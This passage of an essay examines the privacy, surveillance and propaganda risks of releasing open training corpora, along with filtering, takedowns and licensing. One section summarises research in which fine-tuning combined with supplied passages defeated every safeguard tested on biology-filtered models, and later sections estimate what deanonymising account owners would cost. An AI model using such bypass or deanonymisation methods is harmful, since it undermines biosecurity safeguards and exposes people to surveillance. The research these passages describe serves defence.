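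Publishing links instead of the content itself can also become a way to avoid responsibility. Hong and colleagues describe someone who found their own medical records through LAION-5B, a set of five billion image links. One of LAION's researchers replied that the website was responsible, since the dataset's builders "are not hosting any of these images".

### What Dolma's filters take out

Removing content before release is the only one of these measures that later copying can't undo, because the copies lack that content too. How much it helps depends on what the filters recognise. *Dolma*'s rules mask email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, and drop any page with six or more of them. Together, these rules affected less than 0.2% of the web data.

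Here is an invented paragraph from the website of an invented choir:

> I'm Alena Marchuk, and I teach chemistry at the high school in Harlan Falls. I left Minsk after the 2020 protests, but my brother Pavel still drives a tram there. On Sundays I lead the Belarusian choir at St Anne's. Email alena.marchuk@example.org or call 202-555-0142.

The language filter keeps this because it is in English. The filter for incomplete lines keeps it because it ends in a full stop, although if the contact details had stood on a separate line without one, that filter would have deleted them by accident. The toxicity classifier should find nothing to object to. The personal-data rules then find two details, which is fewer than six, and mask both:

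> I'm Alena Marchuk, and I teach chemistry at the high school in Harlan Falls. I left Minsk after the 2020 protests, but my brother Pavel still drives a tram there. On Sundays I lead the Belarusian choir at St Anne's. Email (masked) or call (masked).

Masking leaves her name, job, town, church and reason for leaving in the corpus, along with the page's web address. An official in Minsk who searched the corpus for people who left after the protests would find her. The official would also find Pavel, who didn't write the paragraph and still lives within the official's reach. An investigator needs the masked details least, since the school's site probably lists an email address for her.

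Masking names would make a simple search harder, but a patient reader could still identify the person. Very few people can be a chemistry teacher in Harlan Falls who came from Minsk and leads a Belarusian choir, and language models are good at combining clues like these. Ai2 would have had to delete nearly all of the paragraph to make it safe.

The six-item rule works much better on lists. If the choir had posted its members' phone numbers, the rule would have removed the whole page, including the names. That protects people from spam and harassment, and it would also remove a leaked membership list with enough contact details, but not a list of names alone.

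Ai2 also removed copyright notices from the top of code files to improve quality. Those notices often name the programmer, so this incidentally removed some personal data, but the metadata still includes the repository's name.

Baack and colleagues cite Dolma and FineWeb as examples of effective removal of identifiers such as email addresses and phone numbers. That is generous, because the two filters only remove text that is easy to match. The small share they tagged shows that people seldom write their phone numbers on web pages, but it doesn't measure how often they write about themselves.

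### What the CommonPool audit found

The best evidence on what filters miss comes from Hong and colleagues' audit of CommonPool, the DataComp collection of 12.8 billion image links and captions drawn from Common Crawl. Its builders had filtered out sexual content and supplied software that blurs faces as users download the images. They still warned in *DataComp* (2023) that sensitive data was "highly likely" at that scale and that people might be identifiable even with blurred faces.

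The auditors found credit card and passport numbers. They estimated that at least 136,000 of the images showed résumés, and that the blurring tool, which ran on billions of images, missed real faces in at least 100 million of them. In the builders' own tests, the face detector had found 90.53% of faces, compared with 93.75% for a commercial system from Amazon.

Users can also switch off the blurring with a setting. To make the blurring work, the builders published the position of every detected face, so someone who wants to collect faces can use those positions to find them.

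These counts don't apply to text corpora, which contain no pictures, but the résumés suggest what personal information would remain in one. A résumé usually has one email address and one phone number, so Dolma's rules would mask those two and keep the person's schools, employers and dates.

### Removal on request

A releaser can also delete text when the person concerned asks. Baack and colleagues recommend setting up a procedure for this before release and encouraging users to switch to the updated version. BigCode, the project behind the code corpus The Stack, has a tool that shows programmers whether their work is included, and it checks their identity through their GitHub accounts.

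Web text is harder to remove. Suppose FineWeb contains a paragraph about Alena Marchuk. To have it removed, she would have to know that FineWeb exists, find four sentences among 18.5 trillion tokens and prove that they are about her, perhaps by sending Hugging Face more personal details than the paragraph contains. If the company then deleted the paragraph, it would still be in Common Crawl, in earlier downloads of FineWeb and in any mixture made from them. Hong and colleagues regard opt-outs as weak because they place the work on people who usually don't know they are in the data.

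A search tool makes removal requests possible, but it can also be misused. LAION's researchers defended their image search by saying that people could use it to find and report their own pictures. Hong and colleagues answer that an adversary could use it to gather information about somebody else. A page where anyone could type a name and see every matching passage in FineWeb would carry the same risk. BigCode's identity check suggests a way to avoid this, by letting people search only for their own material, but web pages are rarely tied to an account that could confirm whose they are.

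Deletions also make research harder to reproduce, because to repeat an experiment, other teams need a dataset that stays verifiably identical over time. Baack and colleagues note that this is hard to reconcile with rolling opt-outs.

### Filtering state propaganda

Removing content can also keep propaganda from shaping models. The TildeOpen project, from the Latvian company Tilde, trained a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages on existing corpora, including CulturaX and FineWeb-2. In March 2026, *TildeOpen LLM* described how the team had filtered the data.

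The team first blocked websites in every language, using public lists and its own. The blocked sites included Russian outlets under EU sanctions, the Pravda network, and sites that Latvia's media regulator had restricted. The team treated the sanctions as a legal obligation, not an editorial choice. But the remaining Russian text contained a lot of anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material. That would be expected if state wording spreads to ordinary Russian sites, as it does in Chinese.

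So the team filtered the Russian text further, using an old statistical method to sort the documents into 200 clusters by the words they shared. It then deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents.

The method removes text by subject, regardless of accuracy, so an exiled journalist's report on the war could easily fall into the same cluster as a defence ministry press release. The team accepted this because Russian law had already made online coverage of these subjects lopsided, and it hoped text in other languages would supply other views. It also admitted that it might have lost cultural nuance, for example from forums where Russians discuss these subjects among themselves.

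Nobody knows how much the filtering helped or harmed the model. The team couldn't afford to train a second model without the filter, and it ran no tests of political bias. It warned that the model might still repeat Russian propaganda. The 5% figure measures how much text the team deleted, but the effect on the model's answers about Russian history could be much larger.

Baack and colleagues suggest that builders can label objectionable text instead of deleting it, so that each user decides what to keep. For propaganda this seems better than deletion, because researchers who study state media need the pages that a model developer would want to drop. A propaganda office could use the labels to pick out pages it likes, but it already knows where to find its own articles.

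### Filtering knowledge and filtering skills

Filtering can work very well when the target is narrow. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, wanted models that knew little about biological weapons and couldn't easily be taught about them. They drew up a list of technical terms from the gated biology collection and flagged every training document that contained at least two, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training set. The stricter version of the filter deleted all the flagged documents. A milder version, used for the last stage of training, kept those that a small classifier labelled harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

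They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filters. The filtered models did far worse on questions about dangerous biology and about as well on everything else. The researchers also tried to undo the filtering by tuning the filtered models on the missing biology for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. These models resisted the tuning more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards, which developers add after pretraining.

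A filtered model could still answer correctly if the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer. An attacker who combined tuning with supplied passages got past every defence the researchers tried.

Filtering toxic text has worked less well. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other teams whose filtered models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. They hypothesise that filtering works better on precise facts, such as those about a virus, because these come from a small number of documents and a model that never sees them can't work them out, whereas rudeness or a willingness to help with a harmful request doesn't depend on precise knowledge. When they attacked models from one of those teams, the filtered versions didn't consistently resist tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

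For filtering, persuasive writing seems much closer to rudeness than to virology, though O'Brien and colleagues didn't test it. People persuade each other in advertisements, sermons, film reviews, charity appeals and arguments about football. A list of technical terms wouldn't pick these out, and deleting them all would leave a poor corpus. Even then, a propagandist could restore the skill by fine-tuning the model on a modest set of speeches, or describe the desired slant in a prompt.

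Much surveillance also depends on general skills. A model that can sort customer complaints by subject can sort political posts the same way, so no filter could remove one ability without removing the other.

Facts about a particular person are different because they are as narrow as facts about a virus. If Alena Marchuk's paragraph is the only page that mentions her choir and her brother, deleting it should prevent a model trained on the corpus from learning about either, and tuning on other text would not restore those facts. The weakness O'Brien and colleagues found also applies here, since an agency can still get the facts by giving the model her live web page. Deletion is still worthwhile for pages that are no longer on the web, because the corpus may be one of the few places left to find them.

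O'Brien and colleagues also withheld the documents that their filter had removed, as a precaution. Corpus builders should do the same with personal data, because the pages that a privacy filter rejects would together form a file on the people whose information is most exposed. This precaution is only partial for Dolma, because Ai2 publishes its software and the raw pages are in Common Crawl, so someone could run the filter and keep the pages it removes.

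### Taking a corpus down

A releaser who regrets publishing a dataset can delete the files from its own site. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined what happens afterwards by analysing 946 papers that cited three datasets for recognising faces or people, or later datasets and models built from them. Two of the three, Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, a large set of face photos, and DukeMTMC, which researchers used to track people across cameras, were withdrawn in 2019 after an investigation criticised how their creators had collected the pictures and how others were using them.

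| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original files after withdrawal | still on Academic Torrents and Archive.org | none found |
| Derived datasets still offering the original images | 5 | 2 |
| GitHub repositories still offering models trained on it | 20 | none found |
| Uses in 2020 papers, in a 20% sample | 54 | 73 |
| Reason given | "because the research challenge is over" | one creator apologised for breaking ethics rules, but not through official channels |

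DukeMTMC was the more heavily used of the two datasets, mostly through derived versions, even though its original files were no longer available. Some of the 2020 papers must have reported work that began before the withdrawal, so the counts overstate how many people knowingly ignored it. Many may not have known about it. Microsoft did not suggest any ethical problem when it explained the withdrawal, and neither creator clearly told people to stop using the data.

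A fully effective withdrawal of MS-Celeb-1M would also have stopped some researchers who meant no harm. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) examined whether being in a training set makes a person easier to identify. It tested this on a realistic system, using a version of the dataset cleaned by a group at Imperial College London.

Use of a dataset may decline over time. Peng and colleagues had found 21 GitHub repositories with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, while *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects using it in December 2022. The later count came from searching Google for the dataset's name, which would miss projects that didn't mention it, so the true decline was probably smaller.

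LAION-5B is a best case for withdrawing a corpus. LAION took the dataset down in December 2023, after a researcher found links to child sexual abuse material in it, and published a version without the detected links in August 2024. This gave people who wanted a lawful dataset a replacement and a good reason to switch, but developers had already trained popular image generators on the original.

A takedown can also draw attention to the data. On 26 November 2024 Daniel van Strien, who works at Hugging Face, uploaded one million public posts from the social network Bluesky to the company's site, according to Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024). Anyone can collect these posts from Bluesky's open feed. *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web* recounts that the dataset's page ruled out extracting personal information about users.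 But the posts came with an identifier for each user, and Candid.Technology's *One million Bluesky public posts released on Hugging Face* reported that a tool for finding users by identifier was also available. Hundreds of people complained, and van Strien removed the data the next day and apologised.

Within a week, other people had posted datasets of two million, eight million and 298 million Bluesky posts on the same site, according to 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now*. The largest came with an invented dialogue mocking anyone who objected. At least six more datasets were available, and that December one Hugging Face account added sets of 30, 40 and 50 million posts.

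The later uploads were mostly new collections from the same feed, not copies of van Strien's file, so the takedown did remove the file it targeted. Some of the later uploaders were plainly trying to provoke people who had complained. Others might have published anyway, since the feed was open to everyone. But the result was a much greater surveillance risk than the original release. The 298 million posts were not anonymised, and someone trying to identify a pseudonymous user needs a collection that keeps each account's posts linked.

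Withdrawing a web corpus would do little against a security service that has already downloaded it, and the service's copy would become more valuable as others disappeared. Withdrawal would do even less against propagandists, whose models would keep working. Ai2 has also given up some of its power to withdraw Dolma by promising, under the ODC-BY licence, not to end users' rights. If Ai2 deleted the corpus, the licence would still allow anyone with a copy to put it back online.

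## Should releasers restrict how their corpora are used?

Releasers lose most of their control over a corpus once other people have copies, and some think they shouldn't try to control its use. Others think releasers should at least prohibit some uses. Several Indigenous and African organisations argue that the people whose words are in the data should decide.

### The case for allowing any purpose

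Under the Open Knowledge Foundation's Open Definition, anyone may use, change and share an open work for any purpose. The free software movement similarly has "four freedoms": to run a program for any purpose, study how it works, pass it on, and share modified versions. McDuff and colleagues, who write responsible-AI licences, accept that banning particular uses contradicts these freedoms. They report that the Open Source Initiative began defining open-source AI partly because developers were adopting such bans.

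One reason to refuse exceptions to open use is that nobody is well placed to decide which uses to forbid. Kaffee and colleagues summarise a 2009 argument by Marchant and Pope against forbidding lines of research: nobody can enforce a ban internationally, its wording is imprecise and soon out of date, nobody can reliably predict which work will cause harm, and people can misuse the ban for parochial ends. Most of this applies to licences too. Ai2's old list of forbidden uses for Dolma covered a shop's unlabelled product descriptions but not a civilian agency's monitoring of dissidents. A state-funded releaser could write a worse list, for instance by forbidding uses that "harm national unity".

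Auditing is another reason not to restrict use. Baack and colleagues argue that auditors and affected people need access to training data to hold developers to account. Researchers have already counted state propaganda and found personal documents in open corpora. But this argument supports public downloads more than unrestricted licences, since a licence that banned surveillance wouldn't have stopped any of those audits.

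Baack and colleagues also want to keep a few companies from controlling language models, and note that smaller developers worry more about legal risk. A vague clause restricting use gives a small company a reason to avoid a corpus, while someone who plans to break the law can ignore the clause.

The Open Definition specifies what may be called open, but it doesn't require anyone to publish. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, developers should release training data when possible, with allowance for data they can't release, such as personal information. A releaser can therefore restrict a sensitive corpus without violating any principle of openness, as long as they don't call it open.

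### The case for stating limits

In its code of ethics, the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, asks members to consider whether people will use their work in "socially responsible ways". The main association for language-technology researchers has adopted the same code. One argument for restrictions is that releasers who can foresee that someone will use a corpus to watch dissidents share responsibility for that use and should at least forbid it. Many researchers seem to agree. In a 2022 survey that Kaffee and colleagues cite, 59% thought it unethical to build systems that are easy to misuse.

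PEReN, a French government centre that advises on digital regulation, prefers models that are very open but whose licences prohibit unethical uses. McDuff and colleagues want such licences to be optional for developers. They say there is a justified fear that restrictive licences could slow research or confuse people about what is allowed.

They also expect clauses to work better if the public can report violations, and suggest a complaints forum like one that open-source programmers use. Such a forum might catch a company that advertises a monitoring product, but it would rely on volunteers to judge accusations that are hard to prove.

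### The case for letting the source community decide

Te Hiku Media is a charitable broadcaster that belongs to five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand. It has digitised more than 30 years of recordings, including about 1,000 hours of Māori speakers. According to The Spinoff, Te Hiku trains its language tools only on material people agreed to contribute. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), Te Hiku's own account of its work, describes the organisation as the data's guardian, not its owner. Under its Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) licence, any benefit from the data must go back to the people it came from.

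Te Hiku rejects open release because most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open technology, while richer outsiders have them. It fears being "colonised digitally". It doesn't publish its Māori data and handles requests for access according to Māori custom.

The best-known clause in these licences, a ban on surveillance, applies to an online service, not to a corpus that anyone can download. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) explains that the ban is in the licence for Te Hiku's speech-processing service. Users must sign an agreement not to use the service for surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data or building Māori corpora. Te Hiku runs the service, so it knows who has signed and could presumably cut off anyone who broke the terms. Someone who releases a corpus for anyone to download doesn't know who is using it and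 can't cut them off.

Kukutai argues more broadly that privacy law protects individuals, while companies and governments can also profile whole groups. New Zealand's Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy. Using a model to monitor everyone who writes in a minority language harms the group even if the model never identifies a particular person.

African researchers have written licences with a different aim. Koros and Ogonjo (2025), in *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, explain that standard open licences treat all users alike, however unequal their means. Under the new licence, NOODL, users in developing countries can use a dataset for free if they credit it and share modified versions on the same terms. Users in rich countries must first provide money or another benefit that the dataset's provider chooses, such as training or computing power. Some advocates of openness saw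 this as restricting access to a shared resource. Melissa Omino, who designed the licence with Chijioke Okorie, replied that the communities involved want to share, but openness in its present form "is actually harming them".

NOODL would do little against surveillance, because it governs who pays rather than how they use the data. It also counts a country as developing unless the World Bank classes it as high-income. Tarkowski (2026), in *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing*, objects that this includes China, so Chinese AI companies escape the obligations. Under the same rule, a state laboratory in Beijing that wanted to monitor Tibetan posts would get the free terms meant for a start-up in Nairobi.

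These licences can also increase sharing. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a project that collected more than 5,000 sentences in a dialect of Oshiwambo, a language of southern Africa, and never released them because no existing licence would have benefited the contributors. The paper's Esethu licence is free for researchers and African companies, and fees from other companies fund more recordings.

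Their forecast of how much speech the fees would pay for is hard to believe. They project that monthly fees, starting at 1% of the original cost and rising 20% a quarter, could expand a 10-hour speech collection to 893 hours in a year. Those fees would total about 16% of the original cost, enough for one or two more hours at the original price.

Few datasets use these licences yet. Tarkowski counts one NOODL dataset, a collection of speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language. Amara Hub's *DataTrust Africa* (2026), a set of Ugandan radio clips, also uses that licence.

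Baack and colleagues and the African licence writers both want to reduce the power of large companies, but draw opposite conclusions about openness. Both can be right because they are mostly discussing different data. The largest companies can crawl the English web themselves, so an open English corpus mainly helps everyone else. But these companies can't easily collect good recordings of Dholuo, so publishing those gives them data they lacked.

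### Who is responsible for a later misuse?

Suppose the Beijing laboratory trained a Tibetan monitoring model on FineWeb-2. Critics could call Hugging Face complicit, since it supplied part of what the laboratory needed and could have known that such projects exist. The usual reply is that the laboratory could have taken the same pages from Common Crawl. That limits the harm the release caused, but it doesn't show that Hugging Face had no part in it. A better defence is that Hugging Face published the corpus for everyone and didn't know of this user's plans. This defence weakens as a corpus becomes more useful for surveillance relative to its other uses.

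Even if Hugging Face were partly responsible, a licence clause would hardly change that. If Hugging Face expects the laboratory to ignore a ban, adding one does not reduce the harm of publishing. To reduce the harm, it would have to change what is in the files or who can get them. Supporters of the clause can answer that some users would obey it and that it is easy to add. But it also makes the corpus harder to combine with data under other licences, as Dolma's users probably found.

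Releasers can't foresee every use of a corpus, but the paper checklist for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, offers a workable test. The conference asks researchers to point out harmful applications when there is "a direct path" to them. According to the guidance, better image generators lead directly to deepfakes, but a general method for training neural networks faster does not. By this test, an English web crawl is closer to the general method, because a propagandist would still have to train a model, supply a message and find readers. A file of posts sorted by author has a more direct path to harm, because someone could start identifying people as soon as they downloaded it.

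The timing of this assessment also matters because corpora change between versions, as Dolma did when Ai2 added Reddit posts. In a survey by Kaffee and colleagues, researchers said they mostly discussed misuse while planning or writing up a project, and less often after publication.

It is also unclear who has the right to set limits. Ai2 had no mandate from the people who wrote the web pages in Dolma. Te Hiku has a much better claim, because the tribes own it and the speakers agreed to contribute. But this arrangement works only if the community trusts the institution and is free to refuse. Minzu University, which hosts the Beijing laboratory, could present itself as the natural guardian of Tibetan and Uyghur data, and the people with the most to fear from it couldn't safely object.

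Some communities never get the chance to refuse collection of their data. Running Wolf, who works on AI for Native American languages, told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that a tribe's authority covers only work done within its borders, and that outsiders have no legal duty to pay for the data they collect.

### How authors answer the conference checklist

The NeurIPS checklist also asks whether a paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, and gives scraped datasets as an example. Authors answer yes, no or N/A (the paper poses no such risk) and add a short justification. The answers below come from a handful of papers, so they show the range of answers but not how common each one is.

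Some researchers describe controls on the datasets they release. *Cephalonauts One* (2026), a set of brain scans of people listening to speech, requires users to accept terms that forbid identifying the volunteers, and anyone who redistributes the data must impose the same terms. *DeEscalWild* (2026), a dataset for training people to calm tense encounters, includes only anonymised transcripts, bans use for surveillance and predictive policing, and lets affected people ask for removal. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a set of tests built from recordings of programmers' command-line sessions, links to the recordings instead of publishing copies, so the researchers can drop an item if its owner deletes the original.

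*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) answers yes with much less justification, arguing that the corpora were already public and filtered and that the released models are too small to be dangerous. That is reasonable for a team that only reuses corpora, but it would be a weak answer from a releaser.

Papers use the answer N/A just as loosely. *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (2025) answers N/A but describes privacy and safety filters, which are safeguards. *It's All Training*, from Pleias, answers N/A because its corpus was generated from encyclopaedia articles instead of scraped from the web. That paper has a better case, since few private individuals appear in an encyclopaedia.

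The form doesn't prompt authors to think about the risks of text. Its only specific advice on scraped datasets is that authors should explain how they avoided releasing unsafe images. A separate question on broader impacts lists surveillance and disinformation as possible harms, but authors can answer it briefly. The Pleias researchers didn't discuss negative impacts in detail because their models were small and their sources were encyclopaedic.

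Kaffee and colleagues propose that conferences add a separate checklist on malicious reuse to the ones they already have. For text corpora, three questions would cover most of the risk: whether the files group each author's writing together, whether the text is available elsewhere, and whether a government persecutes the people who wrote it.

### Three hypothetical corpora

The right controls depend on the answers to those questions. The table applies them to three invented corpora.

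| | English web crawl | Tibetan forum posts | Social media posts grouped by user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | 5 trillion tokens from Common Crawl | 3 million posts from a forum run by exiles | 50 million posts from 200,000 accounts |
| Who gets the files | anyone | people whom the forum's members approve | nobody; approved researchers work on the releaser's computers |
| Changes to the text | mask contact details; delete pages on request | remove usernames and identifying posts | replace usernames with codes |
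| Use restrictions | none | a signed agreement with each recipient | a signed agreement, with a ban on identifying people |

A ban on using the English web crawl for surveillance or disinformation isn't justified, because the release adds little to what a misuser already has and the releaser couldn't see who broke the ban. Masking and deletion are still worthwhile, since later copies will include those changes.

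These controls have drawbacks. Each deletion makes it harder to repeat earlier experiments exactly, and Baack and colleagues warn that mass opt-outs could leave open corpora less competitive. The opt-outs so far have also removed reliable journalism more than propaganda.

Supporters of responsible-AI licences could still want a ban to state what the releaser condemns. A releaser can do that in the documentation, where it won't conflict with other datasets' licences. Advocates of community control have a more serious objection, because a general crawl contains text about communities that never agreed to its release. A tribe can block crawlers from its own website, but not from a university's page of tribal stories.

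At 50 tokens a post, the Tibetan forum corpus would hold about 150 million tokens. That is too little to pretrain a model but plenty to tune an existing one on how people write Tibetan online. By the earlier estimate for a 7-billion-parameter model, the computing would cost about $13. A monitoring system needs to understand this kind of everyday writing. Some members may also be writing from inside Tibet.

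The forum's members should decide whether to release it, since they are the people at risk, and those abroad are freer to refuse. A public download with a ban on surveillance would be the worst compromise, because the Beijing laboratory would still get the text and the paperwork would fall on law-abiding developers. If the members agree to share, they could approve recipients individually. They could also follow Te Hiku by keeping the text to themselves and offering a tool built from it, such as a spelling checker, although even a small service costs money to run.

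The strongest argument for open release is that refusing to release text might hurt Tibetans more than the state. The laboratory already pools data from six universities, while exiles who want to build their own tools have no such consortium. If nobody publishes Tibetan text, the best Tibetan models may be the government's. Approving recipients individually would get the text to exile developers, but one of them could leak it, and the members would have to investigate strangers. Advocates of openness would accept that risk to get better tools, while advocates of community control would let the members choose. The evidence can't settle this, because nobody has measured how much a corpus like this would improve a monitoring system.

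The releaser should not offer downloads of the corpus that groups posts by user. At the rates in the earlier example of 1,000 accounts, an agency that ran the method of Lermen and colleagues on all 200,000 accounts would identify about 13,400 owners correctly and 14,800 incorrectly, for $200,000 to $800,000. Replacing usernames with codes would stop someone from looking up an account, but not from identifying its owner from the posts.

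Shuffling the posts so that each person's writing is no longer kept together would remove most of the danger, but also much of the research value. People who study influence campaigns need to see which accounts post together and how their behaviour changes, so scrambling the accounts to protect users from surveillance also makes disinformation harder to detect. Letting approved researchers analyse the data on the releaser's computers preserves the links between posts and accounts without handing over the files. This is expensive, and it tends to exclude journalists and researchers without a university affiliation.

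The positions are closest on this corpus. The Open Source Initiative's definition allows developers to withhold personal information, and one of Baack and colleagues' principles is to minimise harm. The remaining disagreement is about posts that anyone can still collect. Much larger uploads followed the Bluesky takedown, so a releaser could reasonably ask what restraint would achieve. It would protect people who later delete their posts, provided nobody else has kept a copy, and it would avoid giving an attacker a ready-made collection.
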